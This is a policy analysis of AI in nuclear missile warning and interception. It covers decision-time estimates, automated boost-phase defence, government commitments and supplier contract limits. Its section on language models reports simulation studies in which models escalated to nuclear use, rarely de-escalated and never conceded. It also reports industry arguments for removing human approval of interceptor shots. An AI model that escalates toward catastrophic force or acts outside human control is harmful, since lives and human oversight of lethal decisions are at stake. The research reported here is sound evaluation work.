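The real American timetable is secret, but the physics of flight and the record of past alarms allow a rough one. The time left for judgement, J, is

J = F − C − A − B − T

where F is the flight time, C the time from launch until radar confirms it, A the officers' assessment, B the time to reach and brief the president, and T the time from the order until the missiles leave.

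Satellites should report the rocket's heat within about two minutes of launch. Radar takes longer because it can't see over the horizon. A missile launched toward the radar in Greenland from 5,400 kilometres away rises into view after about eight minutes. A coastal radar could pick up the submarine missile after about three minutes. Officers took just under six minutes to rule out the false attack of November 1979, which is a guide to how long the assessment takes. Hillary Clinton, a former secretary of state, said in a 2016 presidential debate that about four minutes pass between the order and the launch. The three minutes allowed for reaching and briefing the president are an assumption.

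| Minutes | Intercontinental missile, 10,000 km | Submarine missile, 2,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time (F) | 32 | 12 |
| Launch to radar confirmation (C) | 8 | 3 |
| Assessment (A) | 6 | 6 |
| Reaching and briefing the president (B) | 3 | 3 |
| Order to launch (T) | 4 | 4 |
| Left for judgement (J) | 11 | −4 |

In the first case, the briefing ends at minute 17 and the president has to decide by minute 28. In the second, the missile lands as the briefing ends. The October 1979 alarm was close to the second case, because the White House aide William Odom thought he had four or five minutes left.

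Small changes in the assumptions greatly change how much time the president has. If officers assess the satellite data while they wait for the radar, and finish when the radar confirms the launch, the president has 17 minutes instead of 11. At the low end of Hays's range, with 15 minutes of warning, assessment, briefing and transmission take 13 minutes and leave the president two. Officers may also be slower than they were in November 1979. In June 1980, the Pentagon called its first conference 14 minutes after the first false display.

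Software can shorten only some of these steps. It can't make a radar detect missiles beyond the horizon, and the flight time depends on the missile. If machine learning halved the assessment to three minutes, the president would have 14 minutes instead of 11 against the intercontinental missile. Against the submarine missile, the chain would still need one minute more than is available.

### Who has to decide before impact?

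The deadline at minute 28 applies only to weapons that the attack could destroy. Hays notes that commanders can recall bombers after launching them, and that submarines are the most likely to survive a first strike, though harder to reach with orders in combat. A president who is willing to retaliate with submarines can wait for proof of an attack, so the time pressure comes largely from wanting to use the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed.

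A strike on the capital creates a second deadline, because it could kill the president or cut his communications. The United States has prepared for this with a line of succession, airborne command posts and, at times, authority delegated to commanders. The Soviet Union instead built Perimetr, a semi-automatic system that could enable a launch without further action by the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, discusses Perimetr in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a February roundtable. He thinks AI could have a similar appeal for a leader who trusts neither his generals nor a successor.

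People who worked on Perimetr later argued that it made an early launch less likely, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait out a doubtful warning. That is a reasonable argument about time, but Perimetr replaces the risk of a leader deciding in a hurry with the risk of the machine being wrong about whether an attack has happened.

### What does a hypersonic glider change?

A ballistic warhead on a 10,000-kilometre flight climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, where distant radars can detect it. A hypersonic glider starts on the same kind of rocket but then descends and glides through the upper atmosphere. At an altitude of 50 kilometres, it stays below a radar's horizon until it is about 800 kilometres away. If the glider is travelling at five kilometres a second, a radar near the target would detect it less than three minutes before impact, compared with about 11 minutes for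 the ballistic warhead.

The glider can also turn. A steady sideways acceleration half that of gravity would take it about 9 kilometres off its predicted path after one minute and 225 kilometres after five. Officers might therefore know that a weapon is coming without knowing which city or base it threatens.

Satellites would still detect the heat of an intercontinental glider's launch, so the glider wouldn't cut the first warning to a few minutes. It would mainly delay radar confirmation and identification of the target. The evidence a government requires before it accepts a warning matters more here than the speed of its computers. Radar confirmation might come too late to use, but a government that accepts infrared data alone loses that safeguard.

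More sensors could recover some of this time. Satellites in low orbit can follow the glider after launch, before it comes over the radar's horizon, and a learned model might narrow the estimate of where it could reach. But extra infrared satellites wouldn't replace confirmation by radar.

### The argument that faster processing gives leaders time

Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for longer conferences with more people. Long writes that American warning already processes infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, so AI would speed up an existing step by comparing new readings with records of earlier launches. It could also add intelligence about an adversary's readiness or submarine patrols almost at once. He concedes that AI might cause a false alarm, but thinks this risk is "likely modest" compared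 with that of the present system. The specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed also named greater confidence in warning as one of the opportunities new technology offers.

This case rests on two assumptions. The first is that processing or interpretation delays the officers. NORAD's two computer faults only partly support this. In November 1979, officers spent most of the six minutes checking the warning, and in June 1980 they spent much of the 32-minute alarm working out why different command posts had different numbers. A program that traced the bad messages to their source could have saved many of those minutes, but faster processing of sensor data wouldn't have.

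The other assumption is that the clearer answer is right. Long's estimate of the false-alarm risk is an untested judgement, and his own example shows how the risk could grow. If software raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack because submarines have left port, it will rate warnings as most credible during a crisis, when the other side has good defensive reasons to send them out. The officers already know about the crisis, so they could count the same evidence twice.

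### The argument that the saved minutes disappear

At the same roundtable, one panellist argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which treats AI adoption as a race. The worry is that a gain in one term of the equation will lead people to change the others.

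Procedures can use up the time AI saves before the president has a chance to use it for deliberation. If the assessment takes three minutes instead of six, planners may use the difference to show the president more options. Long warns that producing options rapidly could cause problems for the people who must choose among them. Commanders might also set an earlier deadline for the decision so that they can launch more missiles before impact.

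Faster software could also raise alert levels by making a riskier posture, launch on warning, practical for the first time. A country can hardly plan to launch on warning if the warning takes 20 minutes to reach its leader, but it can if that time is cut to five. China has invested in early warning, and the Pentagon says China now keeps missiles on launch-on-warning status, which fits this pattern. But China may have wanted the posture first and bought the sensors to support it.

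If an opponent moves a submarine from 2,000 to 1,000 kilometres away, its missiles arrive about four minutes sooner, which more than cancels the three minutes that a faster assessment would save.

Bombers took hours to cross the Arctic, and missiles cut that to half an hour. The computers that processed the warnings were getting much faster over the same period, but software saved far less time than the new weapons removed. But people have also added delays on purpose. After the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command slowed its response by telling duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' in most cases before alerting the crews. Hays gives another example in permissive action links, the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, whose designers built in a delay to allow a last human check.

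Institutions can therefore keep the time they save if a rule protects it. For instance, a government could forbid commanders to set an earlier decision deadline when assessment becomes faster. No such rule binds an opponent, so the argument about lost time is strongest when it concerns the opponent's weapons and posture.

### Does interception need an automatic mode?

Of these problems, hitting a missile while its engines burn allows the least time. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, by two industry analysts, gives the defence about three minutes to decide and intercept. A long-range missile's engines burn for about that long in total, so the figure doesn't subtract the time needed to detect the missile and measure its path.

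If detection and tracking take one minute of a three-minute burn, 120 seconds remain for the decision and the interceptor's flight. An interceptor in orbit that averages four kilometres a second can reach a rocket 480 kilometres away if it leaves at once. Each second of delay costs four kilometres. Because the area that an interceptor covers depends on the square of its reach, the number needed in orbit rises quickly:

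| Time for the decision | Reach | Interceptors needed, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 km | 1.0 times |
| 10 seconds | 440 km | 1.2 times |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8 times |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4.0 times |

This calculation leaves out the time the interceptor takes to accelerate, but it shows that whether a human can approve the shot depends partly on how many interceptors a country can pay for. A ten-second pause in which an officer could veto the shot would add about a fifth to the constellation, and a minute of deliberation would make it four times as large. With five minutes from liftoff instead of three, as in the estimate that includes the short ascent after burnout, a minute of deliberation would make the constellation only about 1.8 times as large.

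People in the industry tend to see the human as the obstacle. Patrick Biltgen, a vice president at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, said "the human is the weak point in the loop" in SpaceNews' *Pentagon’s Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture* (2025). He thought "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, provided engineers had verified and validated it. Sherman (2025) reports a stronger claim in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official for research, wants command and control to make decisions without human input because of how quickly hypersonic salvos and massed attacks unfold.

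Officials want more automation too, but have said less about who decides. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Marcia Holmes, a deputy director of Golden Dome, spoke about automating the network that links sensors to interceptors. That could mean routing data automatically, firing automatically or both.

Another Booz Allen executive, Dan Wald, described a middle course in which AI-enabled fire control keeps people in oversight but moves them from approving each shot to supervising the system (Defense One, 2025). In the three-minute case, though, a supervisor has to recognise a mistake within seconds, and the record of the Patriot crews suggests it would be unwise to count on that.

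Forecast International's analysts accept that boost-phase interception needs AI but doubt that AI is ready. They point to the shortage of real training data and call synthetic data "a gamble". They would use AI as one set of modules in a larger system, so that a single wrong output couldn't make the whole defence fail. Biltgen defended the use of imperfect interceptors by arguing that an adversary who can't tell whether the shield will work can't attack. The analysts reply that an adversary who knows the common weaknesses of machine learning might test that uncertainty.

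The demand for verification is hard to meet. An automatic mode has to distinguish an attack from a space launch within the first minute or two, often before the rocket's path shows where it is going. As with launch detection, engineers could measure its false alarms on ordinary launches but couldn't test it on a real salvo.

Another objection concerns responsibility. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that software in space already makes such decisions in milliseconds, using rules people wrote months earlier, and that it acts before any accountable person can reconstruct what happened. Automatic rules can still be acceptable, because people can test them in advance and reject bad ones, but the system must keep a record detailed enough to show afterwards why it acted.

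### Why the answer differs for retaliation

None of these arguments for automatic interception carries over to nuclear retaliation, because the more harm a false alarm would cause, the more probable an attack must be to justify acting. The rule is to act when p > H / (H + M), where p is the probability that the attack is real, H is the harm from acting on a false alarm, and M is the harm from failing to act on a real attack. If letting a real warhead through does 99 times as much harm as wasting an interceptor, the defence should fire whenever p is above 1%. The threshold is higher if the interceptor might hit an airliner or a rocket carrying people into orbit.

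For retaliation, H is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. M is the harm of waiting, which is limited to losing the silo-based missiles because the submarines would survive. If H is 99 times M, the president should launch only if the probability of an attack is above 99%, and most people would put H far higher than 99 times M. In the earlier example, two sensors confirmed a warning during a crisis, but a 5% chance of something deceiving both sensors left the probability of an attack at 66%. That would be more than enough to justify firing an interceptor, but far too low for a nuclear launch.

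The time limits differ in the same way, because a defence that waits too long loses its only chance to stop a missile, whereas a president who waits can still retaliate, though with fewer weapons. Firing interceptors automatically could even give the president more time if he trusted the defence to stop a small attack, but its test record gives him little reason to.

### What do language models advise in a crisis?

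AI could affect a leader's few minutes by processing sensor data faster, and also by giving advice. Long describes a series of steps that starts from the Black Book, the printed binder that helps an American president choose among nuclear options. The same pages could first appear on a tablet. Later versions could add links to databases, then information the software predicts the president will want, and finally a recommendation about what to do. Long thinks each step probably adds risk.

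Researchers have used simulations to test how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in this role of advising leaders or making decisions. The simulations contain no infrared images or radar tracks, so they don't test whether a program can recognise a missile.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary nations, each choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a neutral scenario, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. One of the five, GPT-4-Base, lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.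 The researchers cautioned that their instructions to the models probably affected the behaviour. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random accident occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

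Each model played six games against each rival and both sides of one game against itself, which makes 14 appearances:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose its only all-out war deliberately. The first column counts every move at or above tactical use on Payne's scale. Because the scale ranks a strategic threat above tactical use, the column may include players who had threatened but not fired.

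Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing, though some reduced the violence.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Time pressure may have made the model more dangerous, but the rules also gave it a reason to escalate. A side that was behind at the deadline lost the game, so it had little to lose by escalating. With deadlines, GPT-5.2's record against the other models improved from no wins in four games to six in eight. Payne also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

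The study is also limited by its small sample of three models and 21 games. Some of the pressure came from the roles, which included a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Payne compares the results with history and strategic theory, but did not have people play the same games. The simulation shows that these models can reason their way to nuclear use when they are playing to win, but it can't show how often they would recommend it to a cautious president.

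*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger and simpler test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended a course of action from a fixed list. They answered every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

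In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but threatened it in 8% to 22% of answers. Models were much less restrained in Payne's games, partly because small risks add up over a long game. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and at 2% a turn, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of games of that length. The actual rates in Payne's games were two to three times as high, so the rivalry, the goals or the different model versions must also have mattered. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, although its predecessor often did in Payne's games.

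In an adviser, the inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages. The five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. A president with a few minutes would probably ask once and never see the other answers. Repeating the question would expose the disagreement, though the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini, was also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

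The advice also varied by country, with the models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

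A fixed list of answers can push a model toward one it wouldn't otherwise give. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 cases, usually to combine options or attach conditions. Real advisers can also ask for more information, which may be the most useful advice when a warning is doubtful, but the list didn't include that option. Jensen and colleagues also had no answers from human experts, so nobody knows whether officials would have threatened nuclear force more often than the models did, or agreed with one another more.

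## Which rules apply, and what do they leave out?

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but most of the wording concerns the decision to launch, and much less covers the software used to inform a president whether an attack is under way. The main American provision on AI in nuclear decisions would probably let a president consult a language model in a crisis, as long as people carried out the order.

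### What have governments promised?

Congress passed section 1638 in December 2024 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, which lists early-warning networks among the places where AI offers opportunities (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text). It then states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

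These examples concern the weapons and the orders sent to them. A program that led the president to believe wrongly that missiles were coming would not compromise any of these safeguards. The policy also contains no test, deadline or penalty. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped draft the section, describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep control over the use of the weapons. That is a fair reading, although the policy's use of "should" is a weak basis for a guarantee.

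U.S. Strategic Command's promise to keep a human in the loop is wider, because it covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. In the March 2025 testimony containing this promise, Cotton divided NC3 into Detect, Decide and Direct, and put radars, satellites and intelligence sources under Detect. This suggests the promise covers the sensors, but he didn't define "critical".

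If "critical" covered every detection, crews couldn't keep the promise. In the earlier example, one infrared sensor produced 86,400 false dots a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take 240 hours a day, or 30 people working eight-hour shifts. If "critical" covers only the reports that officers discuss in a warning conference, they already keep the promise, but it doesn't limit software that filters the data beforehand.

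Cotton also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Six months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Cotton's testimony is evidence of that intent, unless "directly" refers only to the launch order.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, did not repeat the promise when he opened his testimony in March 2026. He spoke of rapid technological change but did not mention AI, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the speech was short and his written statement went into the record separately. In June a Pentagon official gave Bloomberg a vaguer assurance that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational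 decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It was about targeting in general and leaves out the word "informing".

In a joint paper in 2022, the United States, Britain and France used nearly the same words as Cotton, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI. Britain separately promised that year to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems, but that promise doesn't clearly cover warning. The State Department put the joint paper's wording into its first draft of a declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

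The statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is the narrowest promise of the four and the only one that includes China. Russia has joined none of them.

| Commitment | Launch decision | Carrying out the order | Warning and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and United States, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered where "critical" |
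| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Assumed to be the president's | Covered | Named as an opportunity for AI |
| Strategic Command, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered where "critical" |

Shanahan regards automated launch as the risk that governments understand best and can most easily forbid. That would help explain why they agreed on it first. A ban on AI in missile warning would be much harder to write, because its drafters would have to decide whether a filter that removes sun glints counts as AI.

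### What does nuclear certification cover?

Certification, a formal check on equipment rather than decisions, is stricter than any of these promises. SBIRS has passed it, but the newer, cheaper warning satellites have not. The rules are secret, so outsiders can describe only the general logic. Assessors examine a particular design, and engineers who later change it have to show that the change is safe.

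That logic suits a few large satellites that stay much the same for years, but the Space Force is buying its low-orbit satellites in batches from several manufacturers, so the network keeps changing. The satellites also have to pass tracks to one another. If each handover keeps the right track 99.9% of the time, then in a flight that needs ten handovers, all ten will keep it about 99% of the time. An assessor who approved each satellite separately would miss this tenfold rise in the error rate.

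Learned software raises a different problem, because retraining can change millions of parameters at once. An old and a new version of a classifier might each get 99% of 10,000 test events right but make their 100 mistakes on different events. The new version would then get 100 events wrong that the old one got right. Assessors would have to compare the two versions event by event and decide which changes they could accept. Freezing the software avoids this work, but it then becomes less accurate as the sensors age or are replaced.

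The government hasn't said publicly whether it would certify the trained program, its training data or the whole retraining process. It also hasn't said whether a certified display may show data from an uncertified satellite. A label could warn the officer that a report comes from an uncertified source, but an alarming report may still influence an officer who has read the label.

Certification also can't cover every system that might influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone, and far more ordinary military systems that feed them or could. He wants officials to map how AI in those ordinary systems might influence nuclear decisions. For example, a reconnaissance program such as Maven can shape what a warning officer expects without being part of the certified system.

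### How does the autonomy directive treat defensive weapons?

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, has a specific rule for missile defence. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

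Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads that phrase to mean that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself without a person approving every shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a legal commentary on the annual defence acts, cites her reading.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review. To be exempt, a system must have an operator supervising it, fire at objects rather than people, and protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. The Phalanx gun in its automatic mode and a Patriot battery guarding an airfield both fit this description closely.

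Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would protect a whole country, which isn't obviously the same as defending a base, so a fully automatic mode would probably need the senior review. But if an operator selected a group of incoming objects and left the kill vehicle to choose among them, lawyers could argue that the weapon was only semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. The program that tells warheads from decoys might then go unreviewed. The government hasn't published its own classification of these interceptors. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* doubts more generally that the categories are precise enough for new platforms, though it recommends tightening the definitions rather than replacing them.

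The directive governs weapons, so it doesn't apply to a warning satellite or a fusion program. A review of an interceptor might expose the danger of a fusion program giving it a false track, but the directive doesn't require a review of a program used only by warning officers.

The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 authorisation act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress didn't require an update when a waiver runs longer than expected.

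The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision might endanger American and allied forces, and asked what the Pentagon would do if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement. No replacement seems to have been published by early October, so the 2023 text still appears to be current. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of a change, so lawmakers may learn of a new version before the public does.

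The Pentagon has already changed other guidance, revising its targeting doctrine in April 2026. It hasn't released the doctrine, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported that it describes an expected shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In missile defence terms, that is a move from human in the loop to human on the loop. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. It covers conventional strikes, but the sensors and networks that support them often serve nuclear missions too.

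### What is Congress adding?

The 2026 authorisation act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The most relevant to missile warning is section 1533, which requires a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies. A program that sorts heat signals for a few warning crews might not, even if much depended on its output. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the threshold could exclude powerful systems with few users, and suggest that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them.

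The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that section 1512 of the act also requires a security policy that addresses data poisoning, the corruption of training data. The policy covers all AI in the department, so it should apply to warning software regardless of the number of users. But it is limited to security and does not address errors in software that nobody has tampered with.

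One provision in the Senate's version of the FY 2026 NDAA dealt directly with warning. It would have required the Pentagon to speed up an AI platform for merging sensor information, detecting threats and providing early warning across missile-defence systems. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) reports that the provision was left out of the final act. Its removal didn't prohibit such platforms, and the Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for much the same kind of tool in 2026.

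The House and Senate have written different rules for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version pairs an update of autonomy policy with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gives the Pentagon a year to update the policy and requires procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends the use of force. Those procedures would help an investigator after a mistaken automatic shot.

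The Senate committee's version would put much more of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests with Congress. One of the bill's backers, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The bill keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement without defining it and leaves the future of waivers unclear.

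Neither bill was law in early October 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes another Senate provision, for a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and it was still undecided whether the final act would include it. Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon on 30 September to prepare such a command by October 2027. The published parts of both bills deal mainly with weapons and procurement, so even the stricter Senate version might change little for a program that only informs a warning officer.

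### What can diplomacy reach?

In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which include early warning as well as the launch decision. Well over 100 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained and fewer than ten opposed it. The opponents included the United States and Russia, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons.

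The third international summit on responsible military AI was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty held their review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a text. A promise on AI made there also wouldn't bind four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and North Korea claims to have left it.

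Talks between two countries can avoid these problems. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The announcement didn't establish that a fault in missile-warning software would count as such an incident. If such a fault did count, a Chinese officer could use the channel to explain that a software error had caused an alarming change in the alert level of China's missiles, but the United States would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

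### Can a supplier set the rules?

Companies can restrict the use of their software through contracts, and in 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over such restrictions. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that present models weren't reliable enough to run weapons without people. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, answered that the department wanted neither use but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions. Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about who should have the power to forbid these uses.

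In February *The Washington Post* reported a Pentagon official's account of a meeting at which the department's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop an intercontinental missile. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied that he had said this and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without a record of the meeting.

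The question was fair, because nobody could negotiate permission during a three-minute burn. But a language model would be an odd choice for steering an interceptor. It is more likely to summarise reports or suggest options beforehand. Neither side has documented using one to shoot down a missile.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards and published some of the wording. The published text bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 directive. OpenAI said later changes to the rules wouldn't loosen the contract. But a limit defined by the directive doesn't cover warning software, because the directive itself doesn't.

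A supplier also has trouble checking what happens on a classified network. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, keep cleared staff at the customer's site or end the contract, but it may never see the data that would reveal a breach. The makers of specialised warning software haven't published comparable limits. The government could also switch to a supplier with fewer conditions, so contract terms work best as an addition to public law. Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reasonably object that a company answers to its owners, whereas officials answer to elected leaders. But "any lawful use" is a weak standard here because the law places so few requirements on warning software.

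### Which proposals could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images but can't see whether a human is in the loop. Even a visit to a command centre would show only which program was running that day, and operators could install another afterwards. Proposals that depend on the contents of software are therefore mostly useful within a country, where a body such as Congress or a testing office can demand the records. Agreements between rival countries are better suited to actions that leave visible evidence.

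Risk-tiered approval means stricter review for software whose mistakes could do more harm. In Section 1533, Congress already asks the Pentagon to set levels of assessment by the risk of the final use, but does not define the term. One program may have several final uses. For example, a tracker that guides interceptors may also supply data that NORAD uses to assess an attack. The safest rule would assign such a program the tier of its most dangerous use.

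Under that rule, if a nuclear review took 18 months and an ordinary one took three, every improvement to a shared tracker would reach the interceptor crews 15 months later. Engineers could keep a separate, slower-changing copy for nuclear warning, but the two copies would sometimes give different results, and officers would need a rule for those cases. Inspectors with security clearances could check that each program is in the right tier by tracing where its output goes. The scheme requires little new disclosure to other countries and would give them little reassurance.

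Independent testers need secret data, the power to delay a program, and a budget that doesn't depend on its success. The Pentagon has an office for operational testing, but in 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. In the 2026 act, Congress limited his power to eliminate certain cyber red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The pressure for speed remains strong. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes the phrase "speed wins", which Basumallik and colleagues contrast with the careful weighing of costs that Congress requires for AI security.

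Test results could also reassure other countries, but some are riskier to publish than others. An enemy might learn from a missed-launch rate which missiles or flight paths the sensors handle badly. A yearly total of false alarms would reveal much less, and it is the figure that matters most to a country worried about a mistaken retaliation. Congress published such totals in 1980. Other governments couldn't confirm new totals, because an alarm inside a command centre leaves no trace outside it, but totals published over many years would be hard to invent consistently.

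Launch notification is the easiest proposal to verify. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to announce long-range missile launches at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch area and the expected impact area. Russia inherited the obligation. Each side's satellites detect the other's launches, so each would know if the other failed to give notice. The agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. China has a similar arrangement with Russia but not with the United States, which is an obvious gap to close.

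Notices take no time in a crisis and reveal only a little about test schedules. They would also help software. If a warning centre handled 600 launches a year and had notice of 95% of them, crews would have 30 unexplained launches to examine instead of 600. But a program must not treat a notice as proof that a launch is harmless, because an attacker could announce a test to cover a first strike. It should compare the actual launch with the notice and raise the alarm if the place, number or direction differs. The notice also has to reach the crew, which did not happen in Russia in 1995.

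Incident hotlines are harder to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A new agreement could extend this duty to errors in machine-learning software and sudden changes in its output. Calling would use up time when officers may have only minutes to act, so a hotline would help more in a slow crisis than with a missile already in flight. The call would also reveal a weakness in the caller's system, which gives each state a strong reason not to make it.

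Nobody can verify such a message quickly, and a country that wanted to delay retaliation would also claim an accident. The message becomes more credible if the caller also does something visible, such as returning launchers to their garages. A line only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls could at least verify that the line works and that someone with authority answers.

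Sharing warning data could do more than any of these to expose a false alarm, because the other country's sensors might show that nothing had been launched. The recipient can only partly verify the data. It can compare them with its own satellites' data on ordinary launches, and lose confidence if they differ, but it can't be sure that the sender would stay honest during an attack. The data are therefore most useful as evidence about third countries, such as a launch by North Korea that Russia might mistake for an American one.

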